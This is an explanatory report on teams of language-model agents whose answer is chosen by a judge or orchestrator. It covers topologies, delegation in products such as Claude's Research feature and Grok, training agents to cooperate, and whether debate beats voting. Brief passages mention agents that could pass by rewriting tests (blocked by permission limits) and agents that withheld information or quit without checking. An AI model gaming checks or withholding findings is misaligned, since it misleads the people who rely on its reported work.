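# Teams of AI agents that defer to a judge agent: how they work and how far their answers can be trusted

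## What is a team of agents with a judge?

A team of agents with a judge is an AI system in which several language-model agents work on a request and another agent, the judge, determines the answer the user receives. Using several agents can help because a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds where the first failed, and agents with different instructions may catch one another's mistakes. But the system must then choose among their answers, and it can give the user a wrong answer even when one of the agents found the right one. Much of the research on these systems concerns how often that happens and why.

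### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to take some text and produce a likely continuation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Developers who build on these models usually pay for each token they send and receive. They also pay for the reasoning tokens that some models produce while working towards the visible answer. Researchers therefore measure the cost of a team in tokens. Eight agents that each attempt the whole question cost roughly eight times as much as one, before they exchange any messages.

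Everything a model takes into account while it writes has to fit into its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. This includes the instructions, the question, any documents and the answer in progress. The limit for the current flagship models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to its *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Separate agents have separate windows, even when the same model runs all of them. One agent can read another's work only if the surrounding software copies it as text into the first agent's window, where it uses tokens again. Much of designing a team is therefore deciding which text to give each agent.

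In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and usually tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal. A tool is a function, such as web search or code execution, that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. The software running the loop carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context window. The model then continues until it finishes or reaches a step limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the path.

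Researchers are often less strict. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five-agent teams on medical questions by sending separate requests to a single model, each with its own identifier in the instructions. Five such agents are more like one doctor asked five times than five doctors, so it would not be surprising if they made the same mistake.

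### From candidates to an answer

Ji and colleagues divide a team's work into three stages, and most systems fit this scheme fairly well. In the first stage, the agents produce candidates, each consisting of an answer and its supporting reasoning. They normally do this without seeing one another's work, because independent attempts are more likely to differ.

Next, the agents may exchange messages, though many systems skip this step. Rounds in which agents read one another's answers and may revise their own are usually called debate, and the pattern of who can send messages to whom is the team's topology. In a ring, for example, an agent reads only its two neighbours, while in a star every message goes through one agent in the centre. Ji and colleagues tried teams with and without this exchange. In the version they call an open committee, five agents answered, read one another's answers,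 evidence and stated confidence, and then revised. In the other, an evidence board, the agents exchanged nothing. A simple program collected the evidence from their five answers and removed the agents' names, the number of agents behind each answer, and the links between each piece of evidence and the answer it was meant to support. The judge then worked from that board.

The last stage turns the candidates into one output. If an agent does this by comparing what the others produced, that agent is the judge. A judge can be as simple as the one in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), whose instructions are five short sentences telling it to pick the single best answer, or the closest one if all are wrong, and to output nothing else. The other agents there return only their final answers, so the judge has no reasoning to compare and must in effect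 work on the question itself.

Other judges receive much more information. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions whose judge receives the question, the documents retrieved by a search and every candidate answer. The judge scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for correctness, faithfulness to the documents and completeness, and adds a short written reason. It also receives reference answers where they exist. A judge in ordinary use would not have these, so the system's results with reference answers are a poor guide to how it would perform without them.

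### Judge, orchestrator, verifier and vote

Several other parts of a team resemble a judge. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and decides when each agent runs, whereas a judge deals with the results. One agent often does both jobs. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which a central model breaks a task down, delegates the pieces to worker models and combines their results. The central model is therefore both the orchestrator and the agent that determines the output.

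A verifier tests work against something outside the agents' opinions. It may run a program to see whether it gives the right output, or pass a proof to a proof checker. A judge that reads the same program and rates it highly has only added another opinion, though it may be a good one. The roles of judge and verifier also overlap. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the judge's score combines a model's assessment of the answer, its evidence and its reasoning with deterministic checks, which ordinary code runs with the same result every time. Before scoring, the system discards attempts that crashed or ended without a well-formed answer. How useful such a check is depends on what it tests, and an attempt that finishes without crashing and in the right format can still be wrong.

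A majority vote needs no agent to pick the answer. Software counts the candidate answers and reports the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of them. Voting takes little compute, but it ignores the reasoning behind the answers. It also requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits multiple-choice questions but almost never works for essays. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* describes replacing an earlier majority vote with a judge, partly because a count cannot detect an answer that the documents don't support. That is a sensible reason to try a judge, but it doesn't show how reliably the judge detects such answers.

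Judges also differ in what they may output. Selection means reporting one of the candidates unchanged. For example, the prompts in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) require the judge to name exactly one agent from the list. Synthesis means writing a new answer that combines several candidates. The biomedical judge may do either. When a question has one short answer, there is little to combine. For a long report, synthesis can join findings that no single agent had, but it can also add errors from other candidates to a correct one, and no agent proposed the resulting text. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) tests selection and synthesis separately and finds a very large difference in quality between them, so it is important to know which one a product's judge uses.

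### Eight agents and one medical question

Suppose a team of eight agents receives this exam question: a man who drinks heavily arrives at hospital confused, unsteady on his feet and with abnormal eye movements. Which treatment does he need most urgently? Five agents attribute the confusion to alcohol withdrawal and answer lorazepam, a sedative. The other three notice that withdrawal does not explain the eye movements. They recognise a brain disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1 and correctly answer thiamine, which is another name for that vitamin.

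If the agents exchange messages at this point, some of the five may accept the point about the eyes and switch to thiamine, or the three may adopt the answer of the five. If all three do so and the judge receives only the revised answers, it has no correct candidate to select. The open committee of Ji and colleagues partly guards against this because its judge receives the answers from both before and after the exchange.

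Now suppose the agents don't exchange arguments, so five still favor lorazepam and three favor thiamine. A majority vote returns lorazepam however strong the arguments for thiamine are, because a vote counts only the answers. A judge that reads all eight arguments could find the right answer, since only the three for thiamine account for all the symptoms. But it may still choose lorazepam, because the five arguments for it are plausible and agree with one another. The judge may well be the same model that produced them, in which case it may overlook the eye symptoms for the same reason the five agents did.

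For either outcome, this question counts as a success under oracle accuracy. Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct:

oracle accuracy = (questions with at least one correct candidate) ÷ (all questions)

Oracle accuracy is named after an imaginary selector that always knows which candidate is right. No real judge that only selects can do better, so the gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of the reported answers shows how often the team produced a right answer but didn't report it. In the medical teams of Ji and colleagues, who count the answers from before any exchange, that gap was 13 to 14 percentage points. If all eight agents had answered lorazepam, the question would have counted against oracle accuracy too, and no method of selection could have helped. A judge that synthesizes its own answer could in principle still arrive at thiamine,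 even if no agent had proposed it.

Oracle accuracy gives credit for lucky guesses. If eight agents each picked at random among five options, at least one would pick the correct option with probability 1 − (4/5)⁸, or about 83 percent, so the team would have a high oracle accuracy without any medical knowledge. Real agents do not guess at random, but on multiple-choice tests some of their correct answers will rest on bad reasoning. As Ji and colleagues point out, matching the answer key does not establish that the reasoning is sound. A judge that rejects a correct answer because the agent argued for it poorly loses a mark, though it is hard to say that it judged badly.

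### Swarms, contracts and blackboards

Such a team is also commonly called a swarm. In earlier research, the word meant a large number of simple units that each followed local rules without a leader, like ants or flocking birds. In current products, it refers to teams of quite capable agents, often with an orchestrator in charge, so a system called a swarm may still have a leader.

Distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how separate programs can solve a problem together, took shape as a field in the mid-1970s, well before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one of its lasting designs, in which computers in a network assign tasks by something like tendering. A computer with a task announces it, suitable computers bid, and the announcer awards the contract. In Smith's example, a network of sensors that maps road traffic, computer 25 asks for sensors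 in its area and sets a deadline. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors, and computer 25 gives it a contract for two of them. The roles are temporary, and no computer controls the whole network. A contractor may also split its task and put the parts out to tender. The announcer chooses a bidder before the work is done, based on what the bidders can offer, so the award is only a little like the decision of a judge, which chooses among finished results.

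A closer ancestor of the judge appears in Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from Carnegie Mellon University that interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a set of independent programs that worked on the same recording. One proposed syllables, another words, another phrases. Each wrote its hypotheses on a shared database, called the blackboard, where a new entry could trigger other programs, so the programs did not call one another directly. One program rated every hypothesis for credibility. Another, called STOP, ended the work once a complete sentence had a high enough rating or the computing resources had run out, and selected the best hypothesis as the output.

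Erman and colleagues also list three requirements for such a system to succeed. Some sequence of steps must lead to the correct interpretation, the evaluation must rate that interpretation above all others, and the system must stay within a limit on computation. The first requirement concerns producing a right answer, and the second concerns picking it out. Oracle accuracy makes it possible to measure these two separately.

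Language models removed much of the work of building such teams. Smith's computers exchanged forms with fixed slots, and programmers had to write each of Hearsay-II's components for its job. A language model can take on a role from a paragraph of instructions and exchange messages in ordinary English. Several groups built on this in 2023. Du and colleagues had copies of a model exchange arguments, Chen and colleagues brought different models to a "round table" that took their stated confidence into account, and Hong and colleagues gave agents different specialised roles in a software project. Many more designs followed. Ji and colleagues complain, with some justification, that most comparisons among them simultaneously change how candidate answers are produced, how the agents communicate and how the final answer is selected, so a higher score does not show which change produced it.

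## How do the agents divide the work?

A team can divide work in two quite different ways. Every agent can attempt the whole question, as the eight agents did with the medical question above, or an orchestrator can split the question and give each agent a part. With whole attempts, extra agents give the team extra chances. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is

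1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which rises as the team grows. With parts, the answer is usually right only if every part is right. Five agents that each get their part right 95 percent of the time will together produce a fully correct answer only about 77 percent of the time.

How the agents divide the work also changes what the judge does. If every agent attempts the whole question, the judge compares their answers and can pick the best one. If the agents work on separate parts, the judge has to combine them, and when one part is wrong there is usually no other version to replace it.

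Splitting the work can still be worthwhile when a question is too large for one agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes Claude's Research feature, gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed, but a team that split the request into smaller tasks found the answer.

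### From a request to a set of results

Delegation has roughly five steps: splitting the task, writing a brief for each agent, giving out tools and permissions, tracking progress and collecting the results. In Claude's Research feature, a lead agent, the orchestrator, splits the task. It first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window. When Anthropic described the system in 2025, the software cut the window off beyond 200,000 tokens, so an unsaved plan could have been lost.

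The lead agent must also decide how many subagents to start, and models are poor at judging this. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents.

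Some tasks are hard to split because one part needs the result of another. For this reason, Anthropic considers most programming less suitable than research for teams of agents. One remedy is to control the order of the work. The /teamwork command in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, spreads a task over several agents. In one of its patterns, agents convert a large program module by module, starting on each module only when the modules it depends on compile, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Antigravity*.

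The brief matters because a subagent has its own context window and cannot look up what the lead agent intended. Anthropic's briefs contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. At first the lead agent wrote much shorter ones, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. That brief could reasonably be read in more than one way, and one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others ran the same searches on the supply chains of 2025.

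An agent needs the right tools as well as a good brief. If the information exists only in a company's Slack messages, an agent that can search only the web will not find it. Agents choose among tools by reading their descriptions, so a poor description can mislead them. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time.

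Under /teamwork, each agent has permission to use only the files and tools that its part of the work requires. Cornelißen presents this as a way to keep an agent's context from drifting during tasks that last several days. Restrictions can also protect the tests used to check the work. When agents convert a program, the system runs the original test suite on the result, so they cannot succeed by rewriting the tests.

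The simplest way to track progress is to wait for every subagent to finish, as Anthropic's lead agent does after starting three to five at once. This is easy to coordinate, but one slow search can delay the whole group, and the lead agent cannot redirect a subagent that has gone off course.

The alternative is a record that all the agents can read while they work. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks discovered this by chance during four days of directing agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions. The agents kept their plans in the same repository as the code and frequently uploaded their changes. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, another would see the mark and leave that line alone. Once the first agent finished, the second could see that the line was complete and read notes on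 how it had been implemented. Edwards-Alexander recognised the similarity to the blackboard in Hearsay-II, the speech system from the previous section. However, the frequent uploads overloaded the software that built and tested the program, so the engineers made them less often, and the agents stopped getting regular updates on one another's work. Edwards-Alexander doubts that he could reliably prompt agents to coordinate this way again, and he has started building a separate tool for it.

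Anthropic's subagents read a great deal and return only what seems important, so the lead agent can cover more material than would fit in its own context window. However, the lead agent may never see a doubt that a subagent left out of its summary. After reading the summaries, the lead agent either starts more subagents or writes the report. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to places in the source documents.

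### Who can send messages to whom?

The same number of agents can cooperate in very different ways depending on the team's topology. There are four common types:

- In an **independent** team, the agents send one another nothing, and a final step combines their results.
- In a **centralized** team, each agent exchanges messages only with an orchestrator.
- In a **decentralized** team, the agents write to one another directly and none of them is in charge.
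- In a **hybrid** team, there is an orchestrator, but the agents can also write to one another to some extent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares all four types of team in an experiment. The independent team has three agents, whose work is combined once at the end. The centralized team adds an orchestrator to three agents and runs for up to five rounds, with up to three steps per agent in each round. In the decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds, again with three steps per agent in each round. The hybrid team has an orchestrator but also includes short phases of direct messages between agents. The three agents under the centralized team's orchestrator can take up to 45 steps in total, compared with 27 for the three debating agents and ten for a single agent working alone. The number of agents alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation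 a team uses.

Communication also grows at different rates. The table below assumes that in each round an orchestrator sends one brief to each agent and receives one report from each, and that agents who can write to one another each send one message to all the others. The agent counts exclude the orchestrator.

| Topology | Messages received per round, 4 agents | Messages received per round, 16 agents |
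|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Centralized | 8 | 32 |
| Decentralized | 12 | 240 |
| Hybrid | 8, plus any direct messages | 32, plus any direct messages |

In *s3*, a study of how agents can learn to cooperate, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) count N(N − 1) messages for a decentralized team of N agents. They note that each agent receives N − 1 messages, which take up room in its context window that it could use for its own reasoning. In a centralized team, the orchestrator's window fills up instead. The subagents also depend on the orchestrator to pass on what each one finds, so if it leaves a useful discovery out of the next brief, the others continue without that information.

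Claude's Research feature, as Anthropic described it, is centralized because its subagents cannot coordinate with one another. Agents that share a message board are closer to a decentralized team, although one of them may still direct the rest. The most accurate topology at a given cost depends on the task, and a later section compares the options.

### Fixed roles, temporary roles and no roles

A developer can write the agents' roles in advance. The software-project teams that Hong and colleagues introduced in 2023 work this way, and so does ChatDev, an open-source system that writes programs. Fixed roles make a team predictable, because the developer can test each set of instructions before any user sends a request. But every request gets the same team, even if that team doesn't suit the problem.

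An orchestrator can instead create roles after reading the request. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models to do this with two tools, according to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*. The create_subagent tool creates an agent from a name and instructions, and assign_task gives a named agent something to do. The orchestrator decides how many agents to create and what each one does, so it could create a security reviewer for one program and a database specialist for another. These roles last only as long as the task, much like the contracts in Smith's network of sensors.

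Doubleword, which sells AI computing services, built a code review system around the same two tools. Its orchestrator receives a map of the files and can look inside them before it chooses a team. In a second mode, the orchestrator specifies a role, a focus and a list of file locations for each worker, and the surrounding software loads the files. This mode divides the work by the program's folders instead of by the orchestrator's own idea of the tasks. That is easier to control, but the workers may miss a fault that involves several folders.

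Some evidence suggests that better roles improve results modestly. The Batch's *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations* describes how Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo studied more than 150 failed attempts by teams built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some agents had lost track of their assigned roles, while others had withheld information or stopped without checking that they had reached the goal. The researchers then separately tested better instructions, such as a list of checks to complete before answering, and a different team structure. In AG2, a framework for building teams of agents, they replaced a student and an assistant with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

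| System and test | Original | Better instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, programming | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

New roles therefore helped about as much as better instructions for the old ones. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the roles themselves. The new AG2 team had one agent for writing code and another for checking, and either ability might have helped a single agent too. Telling an agent that it is an expert mathematician is a much smaller change, and these figures are not evidence that it helps.

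Teams can also work without assigned roles. In Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, such teams shared findings through a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately. Four agents also compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best versions by a person or by a single agent. Park and colleagues add that separate agents may do better when computing time is short or progress is hard to measure. Because they compared these teams with agents that did not communicate, their results show that communication can help a team without roles, but not whether adding roles would help it further.

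### Who decides the answer in current products?

In Claude's Research feature, the lead agent is both orchestrator and judge, and it writes a report that synthesizes the subagents' findings. Anthropic tested a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, and it scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own set of research tasks. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 38 points or from 50 to 95. The comparison also did not control for how many tokens each used. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about fifteen times as many, so a typical team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a typical single agent.

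Anthropic reports that the number of tokens used explained, by itself, 80 percent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Its engineers conclude that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Separate context windows let a team use more tokens on one question than a single agent could use well. This is a real advantage, but the 90.2 percent figure doesn't measure it separately.

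xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also leaves the answer to one agent. In xAI's *Multi Agent*, the guide to its Grok 4.20 multi-agent model, several agents discuss a request and a "leader agent" synthesizes the discussion into the final answer. By default the user receives only the leader's output. A developer can choose 4 or 16 agents, and xAI recommends the larger team for complex research. In some programming interfaces, the setting for this is the one that normally controls how long a model reasons: low or medium effort starts 4 agents, and high or very high effort starts 16. xAI charges for the tokens of every agent, so a developer who asks for more effort may be paying for twelve more of them.

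Many descriptions of Grok 4.20 name its four agents as Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas and give each a speciality. xAI's guide contains neither the names nor these roles. Verdent, a company that makes programming tools, repeats them in its guide but warns that they come from community reports and that xAI has not confirmed them in a technical specification. The official Grok account's March 2026 post announcing the system, which appears in LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning*, mentioned four independent agents that debate one another but did not name them. The names may well reflect something users saw, but four specialities would not explain how the 16-agent version divides its work.

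The arrangement has changed since an earlier product, Grok 4 Heavy, whose agents worked separately on the same input, then compared their findings and settled on the best answer. The Batch reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they did this by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote. A more recent product, Grok Bot, divides work more as an office does. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), on xAI's website, describes bots that people can share with colleagues and bring into workplace chats. In its illustration, a research bot passes feedback to a copywriting bot, which drafts the changes. Such bots take turns on a continuing job, so there may be no rival answers for a judge to compare.

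Google relies more on checks. Under /teamwork, which it introduced on November 13, 2026, several agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers that Google calls falsifiers determine which ones work. Cornelißen reports that a falsifier can be a test suite, a simulator, the proof checker Lean or hardware counters that measure a program's speed. These verifiers suit programming and mathematics, but most questions about history or business strategy have no comparable test.

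Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes another Antigravity command, still in preview, in which a group of named agents divide a task among themselves and work on the parts at the same time. The agents communicate through a shared message board, and a verifier checks the results. The board serves the same purpose as the plans in the Thoughtworks repository, but it was designed for that purpose. The verifier's usefulness depends on whether it can run the work or only read it.

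An orchestrator can use Moonshot's tools to create and direct a team, but this division of work does not determine who decides the answer, because a developer can add almost any final stage. In Doubleword's code reviewer, the workers may only investigate and report. The system removes duplicate findings, has verifying agents challenge the rest, and passes the results to a synthesizer that writes the report. The agent that designed the team therefore does not have to judge its work, whereas Anthropic's lead agent does both.

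### Training agents to work together

All of these designs depend on instructions, and language models do not necessarily cooperate well when told to. Developers can also train them to cooperate through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the better attempts. Moonshot used this method to teach Kimi to create subagents and assign tasks. Jha and colleagues used it on teams with no orchestrator.

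Their teams consist of several copies of one small model. Each agent has its own context window and two tools for communication, one that sends a message to a teammate or to everyone, and one that reads new messages. The agents work at the same time, without turns or roles, and can ignore their messages. After each attempt, every agent receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens used ÷ tokens allowed)

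S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. A team that succeeds with half its tokens receives 0.875, one that succeeds with all of them receives 0.75, and one that fails receives 0. Jha and colleagues chose not to reduce the reward for failed attempts, because a team doing badly could then have gained by giving up early. They also rewarded the team's best answer rather than the average, because an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem alone and then argue for a consensus.

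The training compares eight teams working on the same problem. If four succeed with rewards of 0.875 and four fail with rewards of 0, the average is about 0.44, so the update makes everything that agents wrote in the successful teams more likely and everything in the failed ones less likely. Idle members of a successful team also get credit, but over many problems, the updates to behavior that is equally common in successful and failed teams tend to cancel out.

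In the first of two tasks, each of four agents receives a private whole number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent must submit all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the difficulty is in sending one's own number, reading the others and waiting until everyone has reported. After training, the teams solved 93 percent of new problems, compared with 35 percent for teams that learned by imitating successful attempts.

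When Jha and colleagues gave agents a shared reward, about 80 percent of teams settled on the efficient solution, in which each agent sends one message to everyone. When they rewarded each agent only for its own answer, 13 percent of teams did. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so an agent rewarded individually gains nothing by sending it. More and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually stopped sending theirs.

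Larger teams have more chances to fail because each agent must collect more numbers. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability q, an agent in a team of N collects all the other agents' numbers with probability qᴺ⁻¹. At 95 percent per transfer, this probability is 86 percent for a team of four but only 46 percent for a team of sixteen. The trained agents, which had practised only in teams of four, did much better than the alternatives in teams of twelve, but every method performed poorly in teams of sixteen.

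Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a cheap version of this experiment in November 2026. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $50 for five hours on two processors. The four agents run on Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model that is tiny by current standards. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the results. Success rose from an average of 6.6 percent over the first five training updates to 82.3 percent over the last five of 75, while the tokens used per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The final version also solved 26 of 32 problems kept out of training, so it had not simply memorised answers. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem reached only 37.5 percent and used about 103,000 tokens per problem.

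These results show that training can make a team communicate much better, but they do not show that a team outperforms a single agent. Hugging Face's experiment did not compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. That comparison would be of little use on this task, because an agent given one private number cannot know the other three, and an agent given all four would only have to sort them. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026) that later instalments will use tasks one agent can complete and will compare teams with single agents on the same budget.

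In Jha and colleagues' second task, agents explore separate copies of the same maze. Any of them could find the exit alone, so teams can be compared with agents working separately. The maze has 391 rooms, and a full search can take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make. Agents that cannot communicate tend to try the first door listed, so they do much worse when the exit is behind the third. Agents in trained teams claim different branches and report dead ends, and the teams succeed about equally often wherever the exit is. The researchers compared these teams with copies of an agent that had trained alone, with the same amount of practice and the same token limit per agent. Six communicating agents found the exit about seven percentage points more often than six separate ones. With four agents, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number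 of comparisons. In the largest teams, it shrank because separate agents also nearly always succeeded.

This is fairly good evidence that cooperation can add something beyond extra attempts, although it comes from two artificial tasks, very small models and one training run for each method. The maze task also needs no judge, because an agent that reaches the exit has plainly succeeded. In the number task, a team succeeds if any agent submits the right list, even if a teammate submits a wrong one, so the 93 and 82.3 percent figures are closer to oracle accuracy than to the accuracy of a reported answer. Someone using the team would still need a way to tell which list is right. Jha and colleagues found that agents sometimes submitted a wrong list even when they had all the numbers, or trusted a teammate's unchecked report.

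## How do the agents reach agreement, and does discussion make them more accurate?

Jha and colleagues trained their agents to exchange messages. Most teams aren't trained to do this and instead follow a developer's procedure for turning several answers into one. These procedures differ in what an agent reads before it commits to an answer and in when the process stops. Both affect whether a correct answer becomes the team's final answer.

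### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is a majority vote on independent answers, which stops once every agent has answered. A fixed rule settles ties.

A debate also starts with independent answers. In each later round, every agent receives the question again, along with its peers' answers and reasoning from the previous round, and writes a new answer. The debate usually stops after a fixed number of rounds, often two to five, whether or not the agents agree. A vote on the last answers then decides the result. Some versions skip the debate if the first answers already match, which saves tokens but leaves a shared mistake unchallenged.

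In a confidence-weighted round table, agents also state how confident they are. ReConcile, a 2023 design in which different models discuss a question, stops when all the agents agree or reach a round limit. If they still disagree, it adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Two agents that favor lorazepam with confidence 0.4 each would lose to one that favors thiamine with confidence 0.9. Weighting by confidence helps only if confident agents are right more often than hesitant ones.

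The fourth procedure, tested in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has no rounds. Each agent works at its own pace and can either propose an answer or vote for an existing one. If a new answer appears during the voting, the vote restarts so that every agent can consider it. A steady flow of new answers could in principle keep the vote from finishing. The process stops once every agent has proposed at least one answer and voted on the current set. The winning agent then reads all the answers and the reasons for the votes, and writes the final response.

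Tian and colleagues ran this procedure with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the team scored 87.4 percent and the best single model scored 85.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5 percent of the questions, so on about 8 percent of them the team chose a wrong answer when a right one was available.

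### Does debate add anything to a vote?

The use of debate between language models to improve a joint answer goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023), which reported better results in mathematics and on factual questions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) summarises several later studies that found debate had no consistent advantage over a well-prompted single model or a vote on a matching number of independent answers.

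A debating team normally votes at the end, so if it beats a single agent, the gain may come from the vote rather than the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing five agents that only voted with five that also debated, on seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medical knowledge. The table gives average accuracy for the version in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

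| Model | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The vote did better than any of the debates and took less computation, because each agent answered only once. Longer debates also did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, the advantage of voting came almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and the two-round debate 76 percent. On the other six tests together, both scored about 73 percent. It is therefore safer to conclude that debate added little to the vote than that it generally does harm.

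### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of an agent. The agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer. Let pₜ be the agent's belief in the correct answer after round t. If the agents it reads hold, on average, the same belief as it does, then

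E[pₜ | the beliefs after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

An agent's expected belief after a round of discussion equals its belief before the round. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. The gambler may win or lose any one bet, but making more bets does not raise the expected total. Likewise, more rounds of discussion cannot raise an agent's expected accuracy.

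Suppose five identical agents each start with three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. On average three of the five are correct, which gives a new belief of (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 5), or 0.6 again. If four are correct, the belief rises to 0.7, and if two are correct, it falls to 0.5. Since all the agents read the same answers, they still share one belief, and the next round again leaves it unchanged on average.

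A majority vote can be more accurate than the average agent. In a probability model of five independent agents that are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. If the agents discuss the question for one round before voting, this falls to 66.7 percent. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents have all been influenced by the same answers, which happened to be right or wrong, so they are more often wrong together.

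The argument assumes that right and wrong answers have equal influence, which looks doubtful for language models. Real agents also read the reasoning behind an answer, and sound reasoning may persuade them more often than unsound reasoning. Debate is useful only if correct answers gain more weight than the number of agents behind them would give. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the martingale result as complementary to a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions.

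Choi and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. No real system can do this, because it would need the answer key. The researchers also tried using the majority's answer in place of the correct one, for example by letting agents keep an answer that matched it. This raised the debates' accuracy to 76.3 percent at best, still no better than the plain vote.

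Two other proposals aim to give correct answers more influence without an answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that weighting answers by confidence tends to move agents toward the correct answer if confidence is correlated with correctness. More varied first answers don't have this effect, but they can raise the initial chance of success. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to privately assess what they read before they update, so that their assessment favors correct answers.

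### When discussion helped

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break the gain from debate into three parts:

gain over a vote = correct minorities recovered + new correct answers − correct majorities lost

Suppose that on 100 questions the majority vote is right 70 times, only a minority of agents has the right answer 12 times, and no agent has it 18 times. If debate leads the team to the right answer on five of the 12 and one of the 18, but to a wrong answer on three of the 70, the team gets 73 right, three more than the vote. A debate that corrects many mistakes can still be less accurate than a vote if it changes even more right answers to wrong ones.

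Zhao and colleagues ran teams of four agents for five rounds on two small open models. With matched budgets, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 percent accuracy in an ordinary debate and 71.6 percent in a vote on 20 independent answers. This is weak evidence for debate, because most of the difference comes from one set of 60 questions on morality. A better comparison applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the answers saved after each round. Across four teams and five tests, accuracy was 76.5 percent using the answers from before any discussion and 78.5 percent using those from after three rounds. Discussion, along with the extra computation it needed, therefore added about two points.

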